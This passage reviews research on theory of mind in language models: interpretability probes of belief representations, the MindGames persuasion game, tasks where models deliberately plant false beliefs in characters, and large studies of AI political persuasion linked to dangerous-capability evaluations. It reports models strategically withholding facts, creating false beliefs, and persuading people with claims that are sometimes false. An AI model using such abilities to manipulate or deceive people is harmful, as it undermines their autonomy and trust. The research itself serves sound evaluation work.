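Pang and colleagues also propose a sign that a model has been trained on such tasks, which is that it finds false beliefs where there are none, for example when the container is transparent. GPT-4 made this mistake, but human participants made it too on the transfer stories. They had not been trained on false-belief tasks, so the mistake alone is poor evidence that a model has been.

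Radically new tasks bring back the problem that Hu and colleagues describe. The less a task resembles the old ones, the more other abilities it is likely to require, and the harder it is to attribute a failure to a lack of theory of mind. That is a reason to use many different tasks, as Pang and colleagues recommend, rather than rely on any single one. Pang and colleagues don't rule out that language models have theory of mind, but they argue that the evidence so far is insufficient. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply.

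### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity as it processes a story. They look for a pattern that corresponds to a character's belief, then change the pattern to see whether the model's answer changes. The second step is essential because a pattern can be present without affecting the answer.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement, for example that the pitcher contains oat milk, and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's activity whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

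They trained a separate classifier on each attention head, one of the many small components that carry information from one word to another. Classifiers on many of the heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance at predicting what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

The researchers then pushed the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that stood for "Noor believes this, but it is false". The model's score on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its score on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. It got both right in 58% of scenarios, up from 31%. Random pushes had almost no effect. So in Mistral-7B these patterns help to produce the answers.

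The gains were smaller in a second model, DeepSeek-7B. Its false-belief score rose from 47% to 74%, but its true-belief score fell from 73% to 63%, and the share with both right rose only from 37% to 38%. The intervention seems to have made the model more likely to treat characters as mistaken without making it better at telling which ones were.

Before the intervention, Mistral-7B usually answered with the facts and ignored that Noor had missed the swap. This is also some evidence against the idea that a model has no viewpoint to set aside, because it is hard to see why a system with nothing to suppress would make this mistake. Larger models may have overcome the problem.

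Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out more of the procedure models use, mainly in the larger Llama-3-70B. In their stories, two people each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if that person didn't know what went into it.

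The model labels each person, container and drink by order of appearance, so beer is the first drink and coffee the second. It stores the labels for Carla and her cup together with the label for her drink. When asked about Carla's cup, it uses the stored labels to retrieve "second drink", then retrieves the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback.

To test this account, the researchers copied the model's internal activity from a story where the answer was tea, the first drink, into one where the answer was coffee, the second drink. If the copied activity stood for the word "tea", the model should answer "tea", and it did when the activity came from the last layers. If the activity stood only for "first drink", the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, and it did when the activity came from earlier layers. Beer was the right answer to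 neither question, so a model that only matched memorised phrases would not be expected to produce it.

The researchers could also change what a character seemed to know. When one character could not see what the other was doing, the model answered "unknown". After they copied in the model's activity from a story in which that character could see, the model named the drink.

This is good evidence of a systematic method, but only for a narrow task. The main stories state who can see whom, so the model doesn't have to work out what a character notices, the step GPT-4 missed with the transparent containers. The characters also lack information rather than hold false beliefs, although Prakash and colleagues found that the mechanism extends to the stories Zhu and colleagues used, which include false beliefs. Prakash and colleagues ran their experiments only on stories that the model had answered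 correctly. They did not compare the procedure with what people do, so the study provides little evidence about computation matching. They also warn against taking the procedure as a sign of conscious reasoning.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents, built on Claude, that plans and runs research on other models. In Pythia-1B, a very small model, the system found an attention head that matters for reporting other people's beliefs. A typical item states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles (it is in New Jersey) and asks either what James believes or where the final really is. Switching off that head reduced accuracy on the belief questions from 86% to 34% but hardly changed the model's general ability to predict text.

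Switching off three other heads had the opposite effect. Accuracy on the facts fell from 78% to 21%, and accuracy on beliefs rose to 100%. The perfect score calls for caution, because a model would get the same result by repeating "Los Angeles" whatever the question was. The items also ask for a belief that the text has just stated, whereas in the Sally-Anne test the reader has to infer what Sally believes.

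## Does passing these tests mean a model can understand and influence people?

Kosinski thought that tracking mental states would make AI systems more useful and safer. Self-driving cars would be safer if they could anticipate what pedestrians intend, and household assistants would work better if they could keep track of what each family member knows and wants. He also expected future models to far outperform people at inferring mental states, and not only in false-belief tasks.

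This ability also appears in research on the dangers of AI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities that could make a model dangerous. One is political strategy, described as the "social modelling and planning necessary for an actor to gain and exercise political influence", including in situations with many actors. Social modelling means representing what particular people believe and want well enough to predict what they will do and choose actions accordingly. The list has separate entries for persuasion, deception and long-horizon planning.

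A false-belief task tests little of what it takes to understand and influence people. The model answers a question about a character, but it doesn't have to act on the answer or persuade anyone. People can also have one of these abilities without the other. Many people can explain exactly why a friend is upset and still fail to change the friend's mind, while a salesperson with one good pitch can do well without learning much about any customer.

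### A game about what to leave out

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested whether models can use knowledge of someone's mind to decide what to tell them. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts to know. The persuader knows all of them, but the target is missing four.

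Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target dislikes fast development and currently favours C. If the persuader tells the target that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target will switch to A. But if the persuader adds that B also slows development and increases public trust, which the target likes, the target will choose B. The persuader can't lie, so winning depends on choosing which facts to leave out.

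The target is a program that always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences, given the facts it has. It accepts everything the persuader tells it and answers questions truthfully, but it never volunteers information. In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader can see the target's information and preferences. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to ask about them.

Of the nine facts, two win the game, two lose it and five make no difference. A persuader who blurts out *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, therefore wins with probability

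(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then getting both useful ones. The product peaks at 7.5%, when *n* is six. The researchers used a higher figure, 10%, as their benchmark for luck.

The 124 human participants won 29% of the hidden games. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 18%, which was not reliably better than chance. In the revealed games, however, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%.

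o1-preview could work out what to say when it was shown the target's mental states, but it rarely discovered them when they were hidden. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people, and it asked fewer questions. People won more often as the conversation went on, while o1-preview did about as well with one message as with eight.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people can plan with theory of mind and that the models cannot. Their follow-up tests suggest a narrower problem, at least for o1-preview, which seems to have lacked the habit of finding out what the target wanted. A hint that it might ask about the target's preferences did not help. But seeing one successful game raised its success rate in the hidden version from about 20% to 60%, and a menu that made it choose between asking and disclosing at each turn raised it to 80%. Although each variant had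 only 20 games, a model that couldn't represent the target's wishes at all would hardly reach 80% just because "ask" was on a menu. Models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o, also asked more questions in these variants, but they didn't win more often.

The human result is also a bit odd, because people did no better when they were shown the target's mental state than when they had to discover it. Some won every game and others won none. Moore and colleagues suspect that many didn't fully understand the instructions. If so, 29% is a poor measure of how well people can work out what others are thinking.

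### Making Sally wrong on purpose

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne test by having models create a false belief rather than predict where Sally will look. The models did this by moving people and objects between rooms. In a practice example, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria, believing a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception.

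The researchers gave 600 such tasks to six models and divided them among 40 people, who worked with a drag-and-drop display. They also turned each task into an ordinary test, with a finished story and questions about who believes what. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, the four stronger models and the human participants did as follows:

| | Answered every question about the story | Brought the beliefs about |
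|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

Of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions and the worst at acting, while GPT-5 was the worst at answering questions and by far the best at acting. GPT-5's answers also poorly predicted which tasks it would complete. It brought about the right beliefs in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and in 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong.

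This is the clearest evidence here that a model can score high on a theory-of-mind test without being able to use theory of mind. But GPT-5 planned for other minds better than the human participants did, which suggests that models can do more than comment on stories. The human result depends on the set-up, though. The researchers built a visual version for people because they did so badly in a text-only pilot. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed two easy tasks.

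The characters are also very easy to manage because they go wherever the model sends them, believe only what they see, and never question why they are being moved. GPT-5's success varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which may mean that it relied partly on familiar wording.

### Opponents that think ahead

An opponent in a game does resist influence. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and 2,099 model agents play two economic games. The agents were repeated runs of a handful of models, so their large number makes the averages more precise but adds little variety.

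In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The participant played the employee for 150 rounds and earned more by predicting the employer's choices. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's habits and allowed for how its own past choices shaped what the employee expected. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less when it just chose a move, but matched people when the researchers had it predict the employer's move first. As in MindGames, a model had an ability it didn't use until something in the set-up prompted it.

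The other game was rock-paper-scissors against algorithms with three depths of reasoning. The simplest did not model the player, the next predicted the player's moves, and the deepest allowed for the player predicting its moves. The best strategy is to reason exactly one step further than the algorithm. Sohail and colleagues inferred from the pattern of choices that GPT-5 did this at all three depths, while people did it reliably only against the simplest algorithm. GPT-5 scored higher than people against every algorithm, and its lead grew with the algorithm's depth.

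Part of GPT-5's lead, however, may come from better records and more time. Each prompt listed the last ten rounds, which people had to remember, and people had three seconds to choose a move while the models had no time limit. The analysis also infers reasoning from choices, so it can't show that GPT-5 reasoned as people do, which is the question of computation matching. It does show that a 2025 model could adjust to how an opponent behaved over many rounds, which no false-belief story tests.

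### Persuading people without asking them anything

Real people have opinions to change, unlike an algorithm or a character in a story. Models can be good at persuading people even if they are bad at finding out what those people think. Several groups, including Francesco Salvi and colleagues, have found language models more persuasive than human persuaders.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* links this to MindGames. The researchers, several of whom had designed the original game, ran it again with OpenAI's newer reasoning model o3. They then replaced the program with people, who in one experiment played a role with assigned values and in another went by their own. The figures show how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal:

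| Target | What the target knows and wants | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | revealed | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person playing a role | revealed | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with their own values | revealed | 54% | 94% |

o3 did very poorly at persuading the program unless it was shown what the target knew and wanted. When the targets were people, it did at least as well as human persuaders, although its leads in the two conditions that hid this information were not statistically significant. In the hidden games with role-players, o3 asked about what the target knew or wanted only 0.4 times per game on average, while stating more than four facts.

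The researchers take this to mean that persuasion can succeed without the kind of theory of mind that MindGames requires. That seems right, but the human targets also made persuasion easier in ways that have little to do with rhetoric. They volunteered what they wanted, and when two proposals were equally good for them, they could go along with the persuader, whereas the program always stuck with its first choice. The success of o3 does not mean that it fooled people. Judged by their assigned values, the role-players almost never ended up with a worse proposal than the program would have chosen, and in 19% of games they ended up with a better one.

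The results are also less certain than they seem. The researchers dropped more than half of the games in the last experiment, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the values inferred from a survey, and the 94% figure comes from 18 games. A person choosing at random among three proposals would pick the persuader's a third of the time, which is close to the human persuaders' success rate in most conditions. The original estimate of success by chance was calculated for the program and is far too low for human targets.

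### Knowing the listener or knowing the facts

If social modelling were the main source of a model's influence, telling it about the listener should make it much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, on a far larger scale than any earlier study. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position, and people rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

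The researchers personalised the models in three ways. The first included the person's initial opinion and reasons in the instructions. The second used this information, together with details such as age and political party, to train the model, and the third used the same data to select the model's replies. Across the three methods, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

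A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. That gain of about 2.3 points is roughly five times the gain from personalisation. Psychological strategies, such as restating an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

Some of the claims the models presented as fact were false, and methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later.

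These results are evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by knowing a lot about them, but they are weaker evidence that social modelling contributes nothing. Personalisation experiments measure what a model gains from having information about a person in advance. Even without that information, the model can respond to everything the person writes during the conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Some of that advantage could come from adapting to the person's objections and some from having more time and room for more claims, but the comparison can't separate the two.

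This also seems to conflict with MindGames, where seeing the target's mental state helped o3 enormously, at least against the program. The results probably differ because tailoring is essential in the game, where a single wrong fact can lose it. In a political conversation, an argument that means nothing to the listener usually does little harm, so a model can offer many and let the listener pick out the good ones.

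*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with real campaign advertisements, which earlier studies had done only indirectly. It presents evidence that AI can be a powerful alternative to these advertisements.

### From one listener to politics

Changing one person's answer on one issue is much simpler than political strategy. Someone building a coalition deals with many people who talk to each other, remember broken promises and have good reasons to hide what they want. The target in MindGames, by contrast, tells the truth whenever the persuader asks. The people who talked to Hackenburg's models gave up nothing by changing their answers, and nobody measured whether they voted differently.

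Even keeping track of what each of two players knows is hard for many models. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different professions and had them try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Two of the words each suited one profession, a third loosely suited both, and the fourth was a common word unrelated to either. If only one player knows the other's profession, that player should choose the word that suits the other's profession. If neither knows, both should choose the unrelated word.

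Most of the 14 models, many of them small, did badly when the players' knowledge differed, often because one player chose as if the other shared its knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost perfectly when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless it was instructed to think about the other player's knowledge. Its good results should be treated with some caution because it also wrote the word lists.

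A model that passes these tests may also be unable to carry out long plans. Slater and colleagues think that planning for beliefs is almost certainly necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to pursue a harmful goal in secret. They doubt that current systems can stay on course over enough steps to do serious damage, though they say this ability is improving. On the other hand, Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model doesn't need every dangerous skill itself, because a user or another AI system can supply what is missing. For example, a human strategist who already understands the people involved could use a model just to produce a steady supply of arguments.

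Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test for such capabilities before and after release, and to let outsiders test too. They suggest high scores in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations as an example of political strategy. These competitions would test whether a model can predict many actors at once, but not whether it can influence them.

Some risk assessments have begun to include tests for manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, includes trials in which models try to change human participants' opinions or decisions. In other trials, one model plays an influencer and another plays a voter. Trials between models are easy to repeat, but a model playing a voter may be much easier or harder to sway than a real voter.
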